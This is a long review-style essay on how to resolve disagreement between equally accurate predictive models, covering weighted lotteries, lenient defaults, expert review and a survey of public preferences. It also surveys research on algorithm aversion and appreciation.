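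Human experts might break up the uniformity too. Creel and Hellman note that a single program can replace thousands of people, whose different quirks used to give a rejected applicant some hope elsewhere. But they are not persuaded by the idea of adding a human check, because they think it amounts to adding a second method of classification, which a bank can do without a human. Jain and colleagues are more critical. They say people are inconsistent, but not even-handedly. If officers at all five banks share a prejudice, the same applicants will be rejected five times, a tendency that independent fair coin flips don't have.

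Jain and colleagues have another argument for lotteries when there are fewer places than people who deserve one. It comes from the philosopher John Broome, who held that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that she get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to the first ignores the second patient's claim. A lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thought much the same about slightly unequal claims, so a patient with a 49% chance of surviving the operation shouldn't automatically lose to one with a 51% chance.

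This leads to a weighted lottery. If person *i* has a claim of strength *c*ᵢ, her chance of winning the next place is

*c*ᵢ / Σⱼ *c*ⱼ,

where the sum covers everyone who has not yet won a place. The two kidney patients would have chances of 51% and 49%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to weighted lotteries on the ground that a very weak claim could beat a very strong one, as when a patient with a 1% chance of survival wins the kidney over one with 99%. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots among those nearer the cut-off.

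They tried a version of this on Swiss unemployment records. The task was to pick the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year, so that they could get help. Eleven models, trained on different samples of the records, each produced a list of the quarter at highest risk. Anyone on all eleven lists got a place. The others entered a lottery, with odds that depended on how many lists they were on. With one common type of model, the lottery decided 32% of the places, and the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, the lottery decided 74%, and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

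So using a lottery can require little sacrifice. But a lottery produces no new information about a case, which is a disadvantage if a phone call would settle the matter, and the public tends to dislike it. Jain and colleagues themselves rule it out in criminal justice. A court doesn't have a fixed number of acquittals to hand out, and each defendant is entitled to a judgement of her own case.

### Giving the person the benefit of the doubt

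If the bank regards its models as interchangeable, it can hardly object when the applicant picks the one that favours her. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-model Fairness*, build a rule on this thought. Write 1 for the favourable answer and 0 for the unfavourable one, and let *F* be the set of equally accurate models. The person's result is then

*f*\*(*x*) = max *f*(*x*), over all *f* in *F*,

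so one favourable model is enough. They compare this lenient default to the presumption of innocence, and to the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The lenient default becomes more generous with every model the bank adds. Sokol and colleagues raise the case in which an overwhelming majority of models would reject a person and only one would approve her. Black and colleagues make the more damaging theoretical point that for any person there exists an equally accurate model that would reverse her answer, whether or not anybody could find it. A lenient default over all conceivable models would therefore approve everyone. Somebody has to fix a short list of models beforehand, and Sokol and colleagues suggest limiting it to models that fit what people know about the task.

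They tested the rule on models that other researchers had uploaded to OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning experiments. Giving each person the best available answer nearly always reduced accuracy, by up to 15%. The exception was the German Credit dataset, where 70% of the borrowers were good risks. There the rule improved the models that had been less than 70% accurate, but this is weak evidence in the rule's favour, because approving everybody would have been right 70% of the time.

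The results from Catalonia are better. Catalan prisons have used a risk assessment system named RisCanvi since 2009, and staff consider its scores when they assess prisoners for parole. Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. In 39% of them, the person went back to prison for a new offence committed within five years. Singh and Castillo then built simple points-based models and tested a pool of 78 good ones on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of those people.

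The models disagreed much less than is theoretically possible. If *r* of *K* models are wrong about a person, then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Singh and Castillo prove that average disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. Suppose each of 78 models is wrong a third of the time. In the worst case, 26 models are wrong about each person, so 26 × 52 = 1,352 of the 3,003 pairs disagree. Two models drawn at random would then agree only 55% of the time. The real models agreed 91% of the time because they mostly made their mistakes about the same people.

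Singh and Castillo suspect that their extra requirements helped reduce disagreement between the models. They ruled out any model in which progress in rehabilitation could raise a prisoner's score, and kept only models with similarly small gaps in error rates between groups. Their search was also limited, so it may have missed good models that disagree more.

They propose giving each prisoner whose case remained in dispute the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. They compared this rule with a majority vote, a random choice of model and a highest-risk rule. They judged each method by averaging its accuracy among people who returned to prison and its accuracy among people who did not, and the lowest-risk rule scored highest. The table compares the lowest-risk rule with single models of the same general kind, built without the search for smaller gaps between groups.

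| On the 1,881 test cases | Single model (average of ten) | Lowest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly labelled as likely to return, among those who did not | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among those who did return | 17.0% | 31.1% |

The rule wrongly labels about 200 fewer people as future reoffenders but misses nearly 80 more who go back to prison. Part of the improvement comes from a gap in the training data. For the later years, the data included only people who had reoffended, since nobody could yet be sure about the others, whereas only 29% of the test group returned to prison. Models trained on such data are likely to be too harsh, so a lenient rule corrects them. Singh and Castillo reply, fairly, that anyone who builds such a system has the same gap in the data. In another field, the data might bias the models in the opposite direction.

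Singh and Castillo's moral argument for the lowest-risk rule doesn't depend on the accuracy figures. Risk assessment is punitive in the sense that the prisoner bears the consequences of an overestimate, and Spanish law requires only a judgement of probability. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring rules, so they can't know that another model would have favoured them. The rule works as an automatic appeal, and every score still comes from one readable set of points. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the rule reduces public safety and applies different models to different people.

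### Building a better model

Modellers can object that these arguments treat disagreement as unavoidable, when it often results from error. If two models differ substantially over a whole group of people, at least one of them is wrong about that group, and past records may show which. Flipping a coin or asking a loan officer settles one application but doesn't correct the faulty model.

Haghighat and colleagues combine their pairwise corrections with a method they call local patching. It finds the held-out cases most similar to the applicant and checks whether the model's predictions for them were consistently wrong in the same direction. If they were, the method shifts the applicant's score to correct for the error, unless the same shift would have made the predictions for those similar cases worse. The bank gets a better prediction for her without an officer.

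A majority vote is less ambitious, but of all the ways to assign answers, it disagrees least, on average, with a model drawn at random from the set. Black and colleagues think it suits governments, which have a special duty to be consistent.

Better modelling probably won't make the problem disappear. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work showing that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite, and that adding criteria for selecting a model doesn't resolve it in deep learning. Extra criteria can still be useful. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to look for the less discriminatory of the models that perform equally well. That would give the bank a decent answer when the applicant asks why it used a particular model. But if two models pass the test and disagree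 about her, the bank would still have to explain why it chose one over the other.

Meyer and colleagues object that a merged answer hides the disagreement, and their objection applies to all these methods. An applicant refused by 51 votes to 50 sees the same result as one refused by 101 to 0. Haghighat and colleagues count it as a merit that reconciled predictions are harder to challenge than those of any single model. That is a merit if they are harder to challenge because they are more often right. But if they are still wrong about an applicant, she has lost her best evidence, which was that a respectable model predicted in her favor. The bank could fix much of this problem by telling her how the original models voted.

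Their treatment of outliers is more worrying, because the method flips an outlier's recorded outcome in the training data. If a borrower repaid unexpectedly, this removes evidence that such borrowers exist, and they are the ones a well-informed loan officer might have recognised.

### Which expert gets the file?

Defenders of the lottery argue that if an applicant may complain that her loan depended on which model the bank picked, she may also complain that it depended on which loan officer was working that day.

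Suppose the bank has two officers, each of whom judges about 70% of the 120 disputed applicants correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 42% of the applicants, or roughly 50 people, and as with the models, each officer will be right about half of those 50. Referral therefore improves the decisions and reduces the number of people whose result depends on an arbitrary choice from 120 to 50. For those 50, the result still depends on which officer handles the case, and nobody has told them so. The number would be about 22 if the officers were right 90% of the time, and 60 if they were right only half the time. In the latter case, the bank would be paying for decisions no more accurate than coin tosses.

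Experts are also less consistent than a model, which gives identical files identical answers. They often differ from one another and even from their own earlier decisions, so the same officer may give two applicants with the same finances different results in the same month. This weakens the case for using experts to reduce arbitrariness.

The best reply is that others can examine and challenge a human's reasons. If model A refuses the applicant and she asks for a review, the reviewer may find that the software worked properly and there is nothing to correct. If an officer refuses her and writes that her income is too irregular, she can produce a two-year contract. Over time the bank can also compare its officers' reasons, notice that one distrusts seasonal work and another doesn't, and set a better policy.

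How far this reply succeeds depends partly on whether the officer gives a reason that another person can check, such as "irregular income" rather than "I wasn't comfortable with the application." The applicant must also receive the reason, and someone with the power to reverse the decision must engage with it. If a second officer ignores the reason and forms her own impression of the file, the outcome again depends on which officer the applicant happens to get.

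Even when human experts change a model's score, others may still use the original. Singh and Castillo mention reports of cases in which prison staff lowered a prisoner's high RisCanvi score and gave their justification, as the argument for human experts recommends, but prosecutors then cited the original score as grounds for opposing release.

### Places, costs and missing facts

The case for a lottery is stronger when the number of places is fixed. If 25 equally qualified people apply for ten jobs, there are more than three million equally good ways to fill them. A lenient default is impossible because the employer can't hire everybody. An expert can always find a reason to prefer one candidate, but if all 25 are equally qualified, that reason will have nothing to do with the job. Ordinary lending is different, since a bank with enough capital can approve every applicant it expects to repay.

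The costs of the two kinds of error matter just as much. As before, the bank has 120 disputed applicants. Model A would lend to 40 of them, making 30 good loans and 10 bad ones, and model B would lend to the other 80, making 50 good loans and 30 bad ones. The table shows the bank's result under each rule, in units of the profit on one good loan. The officer in the last row correctly judges 70% of the good risks and 70% of the bad ones, and the figures leave out her salary.

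| Rule for the 120 disputed applicants | A default costs 1 | A default costs 2 | A default costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to all | 40 | 0 | −120 |
| Follow A | 20 | 10 | −20 |
| Follow B | 20 | −10 | −100 |
| Toss a coin (on average) | 20 | 0 | −60 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the officer | 44 | 32 | −4 |

When a default costs no more than a good loan earns, lending to everybody does almost as well as using the officer and needs no staff. At a cost of 2, the officer is clearly the best choice. At a cost of 5, the bank does better to refuse everybody, although an officer who knew the costs would presumably be stricter. The two models are equally accurate, but at a cost of 5 model B loses five times as much as model A. The bank therefore had a reason to prefer A, which it missed by comparing the models on accuracy alone.

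These are the bank's costs, and the applicant's are different. Singh and Castillo argue for leniency because an institution that imposes a burden on somebody should bear the consequences of its own uncertainty. That is more persuasive for prison than for credit, where a loan the borrower can't repay may hurt her too. The lenient default also works only if the person would always prefer one answer. Sokol and colleagues assume this, and it is true of parole. It isn't true of a disputed mammogram, because a false alarm may mean a needless biopsy and a false reassurance may mean an untreated cancer.

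The case for a human expert is strongest for mammograms. There is no quota of diagnoses, no default is obviously kinder to the patient, and a radiologist can order another scan or compare this one with last year's. The case is weakest for choosing which advertisement to show someone. Black and colleagues suggest that if 70% of the good models favour credit cards and 30% favour cars, the system could show that person credit cards 70% of the time. Little is at stake and the choice recurs constantly, so there is no point in asking an expert. A disputed loan falls in between, and the case for an expert there depends largely on whether the loan officer will call to find out more.

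## What do people choose when they are asked how to settle model disagreement?

Researchers and philosophers have made most of the arguments about disputed cases. Meyer and colleagues asked members of the public, because such decisions affect them. Theirs appears to be the only study to do so directly. They analysed answers from 358 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants' average age was 36, and 59% were women.

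### The eight tasks

Meyer and colleagues suspected that people's preferences would depend on the stakes, on whether the decision has an objectively right answer (its uncertainty), and on whether a positive result from the AI is a reward or a punishment. Because people may disagree about stakes and uncertainty, the researchers first asked 199 people to judge them in a preliminary study. Each person rated and then ranked four of 18 short descriptions of an AI making decisions. The researchers combined the ratings and rankings into one score for stakes and one for uncertainty. They dropped three descriptions that people found unclear or unrealistic, and chose eight of the rest to cover every combination of the three factors.

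| Task | Stakes | Uncertainty | A positive result is | Possible extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a preventive care plan | High | High | Reward | 15 minutes' longer wait for the doctor |
| Putting employees on probation | High | High | Punishment | 15 minutes' more paperwork a week |
| Detecting tumours on scans | High | Low | Reward | 15 minutes' longer wait for the doctor |
| Choosing whom to audit for tax | High | Low | Punishment | $5 fee to file taxes |
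| Airline seat upgrades | Low | High | Reward | $5 on each ticket |
| Rebooking passengers from a full flight | Low | High | Punishment | $5 on each ticket |
| Early access to a discount app | Low | Low | Reward | Two days' slower shipping |
| Removing fake online reviews | Low | Low | Punishment | More adverts, including pop-ups |

"High" and "low" mean above and below the median of the 18 descriptions. Tumour detection had the highest stakes, while care plans and tax audits were only just above the median. People rated the stakes of loan applications, which were also among the 18, slightly higher than those of a tax audit. But Meyer and colleagues didn't use loan applications in the main study, so its findings apply to the bank only by analogy.

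### What people chose

The main study began with a short lesson in which two AIs sorted pictures of cats and dogs. Each got four out of five pictures right but a different one wrong, and the lesson explained that this is common. Participants who twice failed a question on the lesson were excluded.

Each participant then read about one of the eight tasks and rated the AI's fairness. Next they learned of a second AI that agreed with human experts as often as the first did but sometimes disagreed with the first. They wrote how the organisation should decide when the two disagreed, and rated the first AI again. Finally, they made eight choices, each between two randomly drawn ways of settling a disagreement. Each option was randomly assigned either no extra cost or the small cost shown in the table.

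The options were the same six that the bank had for its disputed applicants. Meyer and colleagues left out the lenient default where it made no sense. An airline, for example, can't give a seat upgrade to everyone either model selects. An option that people neither liked nor disliked would win half its comparisons.

| Way of settling the case | Comparisons won | People who suggested it before seeing the options |
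|---|---|---|
| Ask a human expert | 79.5% | 244 |
| Build a more complex model | About 60% | 14 |
| Default to the favourable answer | About 58% | 21 |
| Keep the original model | About 42% | 19 |
| Default to the unfavourable answer | About 33% | 9 |
| Draw lots | 27.9% | 10 |

Meyer and colleagues report the rates for the human expert and the lottery directly, and the other four can be calculated from the differences they give. The human expert did significantly better than every other option in statistical tests, and the lottery did significantly worse than every option except the unfavourable default.

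Each of these rates, including the human's 79.5%, is an average over the alternatives that option was compared with. A rough calculation suggests that people would choose the human over its closest rival, a more complex model, about 70% of the time, assuming that an option's appeal doesn't depend on the alternative.

In their written answers, 244 of the 358 participants (68%) suggested turning to a human. Only 14 suggested a more complex model, although that option came second once people saw it on a list. Another 17 proposed a specific rule for the task, and six would have consulted the person concerned, for example by asking a passenger whether they minded being rebooked.

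### Stakes and costs

People chose the human in roughly 84% of comparisons for high-stakes tasks and 75% for low-stakes ones, a difference of about 10 percentage points. Meyer and colleagues had predicted this difference. They had also predicted that high stakes would favour a more complex model and that low stakes would favour keeping one model or drawing lots, but those differences were not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. People chose the unfavourable default more often for low-stakes tasks, by about 17 percentage points, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

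The extra support for the human in the high-stakes cases may be partly due to how the cases were described. All four high-stakes descriptions included someone who could correct the AI or check its work afterwards. For example, doctors could override it, a human review had to come before any dismissal, and an investigation had to confirm any tax fraud. None of the low-stakes descriptions did, and in three of them the AI's decisions were final. Someone who has just read that doctors can override an AI may find it natural to let a doctor settle the disagreement.

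The written answers don't follow the stakes very closely either. The share of people who suggested a human was 84% for tumours and 81% for both care plans and probation, but only 51% for tax audits. Meyer and colleagues think this is because patients and employees usually know their doctor or manager and expect to be able to reason with them, whereas an audit already feels impersonal and random. That doesn't explain the 78% who suggested a human for fake reviews, since hardly anyone knows a website's moderators. People may have thought that a moderator could read the review and tell whether it was fake. The share was 48% for seat upgrades, where an expert has little to find out.

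On average, people chose options with a charge of about $5 or a similar nuisance 22.5 points less often than options without one. This effect was at least as large as the human's 18.8-point lead over a more complex model. The human's lead over the lottery was more than 50 points, so people would still clearly prefer the human to the lottery if only the human came with such a charge.

In three high-stakes tasks (tumour detection, care plans and probation), it made no significant difference to people's choices whether an option took an extra 15 minutes of somebody's time. This may be because 15 minutes seemed trivial, so the result doesn't show that people will accept extra time or expense for a careful decision when it matters. No other task used the 15 minutes, and in tax audits, which were also high-stakes, the extra cost was $5 and people did mind it. With only about 45 people per task,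 a real effect could also have gone undetected. Options that took the extra time won 44% of their comparisons for tumours, 47% for care plans and 45% for probation, all slightly below half.

The options also differ in what they would really cost. In the survey, a lottery was as likely as a doctor to carry the extra charge, which helps to measure preferences but doesn't reflect a hospital's actual costs. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that humans can't settle every disputed case if there are too many, and that in some settings it may be better to replace the AI with published rules. They also suggest combining the two most popular options, by using a better model to reduce the number of disputes and a human to settle the rest. The ensembles that Lockfisch and colleagues tested on medical images are one version of this. It is reasonable to guess that such a combination would be popular, but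 the survey didn't offer participants one.

### Why the fairness ratings hardly moved

Participants rated their agreement with four statements about the AI on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−3) to "strongly agree" (3). The two statements about outcomes were that the AI would make good decisions and that it would make fair ones. The two about appropriateness were that it was appropriate for the organisation to use AI for this task and that the participant would feel comfortable if the organisation used AI to make a decision about them.

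Meyer and colleagues expected the ratings to fall once people learned of the second model, but the average rating rose by less than 0.01 points. Agreement with the two statements about outcomes fell by an average of 0.122 points, while agreement with the two about appropriateness rose by an average of 0.131. The first ratings averaged 0.79 for low-stakes tasks and 0.05 for high-stakes ones, so the kind of decision affected people's ratings far more than whether a second model disagreed.

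Both changes are small. A fall of 0.122 is equivalent to about one person in eight moving down one step and everyone else staying put. The gap between the two changes is statistically significant, but Meyer and colleagues found it by exploring the data and had not predicted it. It also contrasts with scholars' focus on procedural fairness.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because both statements about appropriateness concern whether to use AI at all, not the harm that scholars have in mind. Someone can agree with Black and colleagues that the bank can't easily justify choosing model A over model B, and still think it appropriate for banks to use AI. People did have strong views on how to settle a disagreement, which was the subject of the paired choices.

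The order of the questions may also have hidden a fall in the ratings. Participants gave their first ratings after the lesson, when they already knew that equally good models often make different mistakes, so the second ratings measure only the added effect of hearing that this particular AI had a competing model. Just before the second ratings, participants had also written down how to deal with disagreements. About two thirds had proposed involving a human, and some of them may then have rated the AI as if the organisation would take their advice, which could explain why the ratings of appropriateness rose.

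Meyer and colleagues consider other explanations. The experts may be wrong, and multiplicity may matter less than they think, or only when many organisations use the same model, as Creel and Hellman argue. People may care more about being able to appeal or get an explanation, or they may not have understood the problem well enough to see the risk. The evidence for the last explanation is weak, because people who used AI at work or in their studies responded much like everyone else, and the time participants spent on the survey was barely related to how their ratings changed. However, using AI is a crude measure of understanding it.

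In the study, learning of the second model did not change the overall ratings and lowered the outcome ratings by about an eighth of a point. Some later work overstates this result. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, cites the study as evidence that stakeholders "routinely perceive" this kind of arbitrariness as "fundamentally unfair". The participants did dislike some ways of dealing with disagreement, but that is a separate finding from how they judged the disagreement itself.

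### Does the survey favour the expert?

In all eight descriptions, the organisation checked the AI against human experts and found that it agreed with them "most of the time". The second AI passed the same test. Testing the AIs this way makes human experts the standard of correctness, which gives participants a good reason to choose one. This objection is an inference from the survey's wording, and Meyer and colleagues do not list it among their limitations.

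Suppose a website's moderators have judged 1,000 reviews, and two AIs each match the moderators on 900 but disagree with each other on 120. As with the bank's models, each AI must match the moderators on exactly 60 of those 120. A coin flip between the AIs' answers would also match them on about 60. A moderator would match them on all 120, or nearly all if moderators sometimes disagree among themselves. If participants can judge quality only by agreement with moderators, asking a moderator is obviously the best option. They could reach that conclusion without trusting human judgement in general or disliking lotteries.

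The illustrations support the same conclusion. In the lesson about cats and dogs, each picture had a right answer that didn't depend on an expert. In the illustration for fake reviews, one circle contained the reviews a human moderator would delete, and two others showed how much each AI's deletions overlapped with those reviews.

Meyer and colleagues had sensible reasons for describing accuracy this way. They didn't want participants to fix on a particular number, and some of the tasks have no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. The description is also realistic for some systems, since a website may have no better test of a fake review than its moderators' opinion. But whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion, and a bank can wait to see whether borrowers repay. Experts can be wrong in those cases, and a survey that treats their answers as correct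 can't show what people would choose if they knew that.

Participants were also not told how often experts make mistakes, how often two experts disagree, or whether the expert would know anything that the AIs didn't. The preliminary study asked people whether a well-designed AI could make better decisions than a human expert at each task. The main study did not, so we cannot tell whether those who chose the human thought the human would be more accurate. Meyer and colleagues suggest that some may have expected a human to be open to persuasion.

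The description of the more complex model gave no accuracy figure either, and participants had just learned that two good AIs could contradict each other. Some probably assumed that a more complex model would be better, and others that it would only add another opinion of the same kind. A 60% win rate is respectable under those conditions.

The paired-choice format is a strength. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) used paired choices in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* to study how people think services should be allocated. They cite evidence that such choices reliably identify the factors behind real decisions and that rating scales do not. This is a reason to give more weight to the human's 79.5% than to the tiny changes in the fairness ratings. But paired choices don't show why people prefer an option, and they can't correct for a description that makes one option look better than it is.

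Participants gave their written answers before seeing the options, so these answers show that the preference for a human was not just an effect of the list. But participants had already read that human experts were the standard for both AIs, so the same objection applies, and the written answers don't independently confirm the choices.

Meyer and colleagues list further limits. The participants were all in the United States, and views of fairness vary between cultures. The situations were hypothetical, and people sometimes choose differently when the consequences are real. No participant was told that the models disagreed about them. Meyer and colleagues expect that being told this would lower the fairness ratings, since people tend to judge a system more harshly when its decision goes against them.

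### Lotteries and the single model

The lottery's poor result is awkward for philosophers who defend lotteries as a fair way to share scarce goods. Meyer and colleagues suggest that a lottery may seem too crude once an AI is involved, because people assume that a machine that learns from data could find the best answer. The lottery may also have done poorly because most of the tasks involve nothing scarce. For example, few people would want a coin toss to decide whether they get further tests for a tumour.

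People suggested a lottery more often when places were limited. Five of the ten people who suggested one unprompted had read about seat upgrades, and two more had read about rebooking passengers from a full flight. In the paired choices, the lottery did about 11 points better for rewards than for punishments. The numbers are small and the comparisons were unplanned, but the results fit Jain and colleagues' argument for lotteries when places are scarce.

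Other evidence suggests that people don't generally dislike leaving decisions to chance. In the experiments reported in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney. When they had to pick one, they overwhelmingly favoured a patient who had one fewer alcoholic drink a week, but they often chose to flip a coin when that was an option. One interpretation in the paper is that flipping a coin seemed fairer than relying on such a trivial difference.

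Those participants had to make the decision themselves, whereas Meyer and colleagues' participants could pass it to a doctor or a manager. A person may think a coin flip is fairer than her own arbitrary choice and still prefer an expert to a coin flip. If so, the lottery's 27.9% partly reflects how attractive the other options were.

The same is true of keeping the original model, where it matters more. Meyer and colleagues describe participants as strongly against this option, and UC San Diego's account of the research, *When the Stakes are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?*, reports that they "balked" at it. But it won about 42% of its comparisons, and many of its losses were to the human expert. On the same rough assumption as before, it would win just under half of its comparisons if the human were not an option, and the lottery would win about a third. People do seem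 to dislike lotteries here, but there is better evidence that they prefer an expert to a single model than that they object to using one model.

Participants preferred the original model to the lottery by about 14 points, although the model is no more accurate on disputed cases. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically the same for someone who encounters the system only once, because she can't tell in advance which answer either will give. They suggest that people value the predictability of a fixed model, or feel that somebody can be held accountable for it. The wording may also have helped, because "original" makes the first AI sound like the established choice, although neither AI performed better.

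### Trust in experts, or dislike of everything else?

No replication or direct follow-up appears to have been published by early December 2026, but two experiments from that year are closely related. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested whether the choice between two equally accurate models affected reviewers' final decisions on applications to a selective college. Each reviewer saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. The study concerns how experts use a model's score, not whether applicants want an expert to decide.

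In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made judgements with advice from several AIs. When all the AIs agreed, people were more likely to change their own answer to match. Disagreement made them less willing to follow the majority, but did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. Seeing AIs disagree may therefore lower people's trust in AI advice, which could be one reason for preferring a human in a disputed case. But the participants made the decisions themselves and were not asked who should make them.

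To find out why people choose the human, an experiment would have to vary what they know about the expert. Researchers could describe the bank's 120 disputed loan applicants and explain that they had checked both models against actual repayments, not against loan officers' opinions. Every participant would learn that each model is correct on about 60 of the 120, no better than a coin toss. Different groups would read that a loan officer is correct on about 60, 84 or 108, and another group would get no figure for her. A further group would get the original wording, which judges the models by how well they agree with experts.

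If people choose the officer because they trust her judgement, her lead over the lottery should shrink as her stated accuracy falls, and disappear at 60. If people still prefer her at 60, they want something from her other than accuracy. They might want reasons or a hearing, so half of the participants should read that she will speak to the applicant and explain her decision, and the other half that she will only read the file and give no reasons. If people prefer the officer even when she only reads the file, gives no reasons and is no more accurate than the lottery, they either value having a human decide for its own sake or dislike the lottery.

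Paired choices can't separate those last two possibilities, because one option wins only when another loses. Participants should therefore also rate each option on its own as acceptable or unacceptable, and some should never see the option of a human officer. If this group still finds the lottery unacceptable, they dislike the lottery itself. If most of them accept it, the lottery lost in the original survey because participants had an option they liked better.

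The experiment could also use a real decision. Researchers could offer participants a bonus that depends on a model's prediction about them, tell some of them that an equally good model predicts the opposite, and let them choose who or what settles the disagreement. Choosing human review should cost them part of the bonus and choosing a coin flip should be free, because outside a survey human review costs money and a coin flip costs almost nothing.

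## When do people prefer a human decision-maker to an algorithm?

Meyer and colleagues asked people how to settle a disagreement between two models. Psychologists have more often studied a simpler choice, between one algorithm and one person. These simpler experiments help explain why so many people in Meyer and colleagues' study wanted an expert to decide disputed cases, and when people might not. One well-known paper reports evidence of algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even where an algorithm does at least as well. Another well-known paper reports evidence of algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's. The two findings seem at first to contradict each other.

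### Before and after seeing an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer. They read the applications of real past students and predicted each student's success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

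Some participants first made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's predictions and errors, a third saw both their own and the model's, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it, which was a mistake. Human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and nearly twice as large in two other experiments, where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Of the people across the five experiments who saw both the model's results and the human ones, 83% saw the model do better. The group as a whole still chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results.

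Seeing the model's results also reduced participants' confidence in it more than seeing their own results reduced their confidence in themselves, even though the model made smaller errors. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, but this difference was not statistically significant.

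Part of the reason may be that people expect too much. In the largest experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and they got 2.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took an average. Logg and colleagues calculated

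weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Scores measure how far people move from their first guess toward the advice, so someone who guesses 143, is advised 163 and then guesses 153 scores 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from the earlier participants. People also gave an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). When 119 researchers tried to predict this last result, on average they expected people to give the human advice more weight.

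Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task, with a bonus for accuracy. In this experiment, 88% of people bet on the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves.

The two papers are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model, or were roughly indifferent, before they saw any errors. Logg and colleagues complain that later writers cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, when it studied how people react to seeing an algorithm err.

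Self-confidence also explains some of the reluctance. In both papers, people were more willing to bet on the algorithm when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves. Self-confidence matters less for the bank's applicant, who isn't choosing between the model's judgment and their own. But the other participant was a stranger with no special knowledge, so the 88% doesn't show that people would choose an algorithm over a trained loan officer.

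Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. Among people who received an algorithm's advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

### What the meta-analyses add

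In the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision and more than 80,000 participants. They conclude that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives examples: people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

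Meta-analyses usually report the size of a preference as Cohen's *d*. Here it is

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary. A negative *d* means that people favoured the human. The table gives figures from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, after Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers. The last column translates each *d* into the chance that a randomly chosen response to AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human, assuming that both follow bell curves with the same spread.

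| Do people see AI as more capable? | Do they want personal treatment? | *d* | Chance that the response to AI is more favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 58% |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | 38% |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | 40% |
| No | No | −0.47 | 37% |

People favour the human if either condition fails, and the preference is about as strong if both fail. People who want someone to consider their circumstances may therefore prefer a human even when the model is more accurate. However, results vary a great deal between studies. Even when both conditions hold, Qin and colleagues expect 80% of studies to find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a slight preference for humans.

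The theory doesn't fit every result neatly. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when predicting whom a stranger would find attractive, which seems a very personal task. The human advice came from 48 other strangers, so participants may have thought that neither source could offer personal treatment.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that, on average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (*d* = −0.21). If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this is a difference of about 0.3 points. A randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

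Results also vary widely between studies. A new experiment could plausibly produce a *d* anywhere from about −1.2, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.8, a strong preference for AI. Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance in transport and public safety than in business and management. Resistance also depended on the label, and was stronger for robots than for "algorithms" or "AI assistants". Qin and colleagues found the opposite about robots, which suggests that such comparisons depend on which studies the researchers include.

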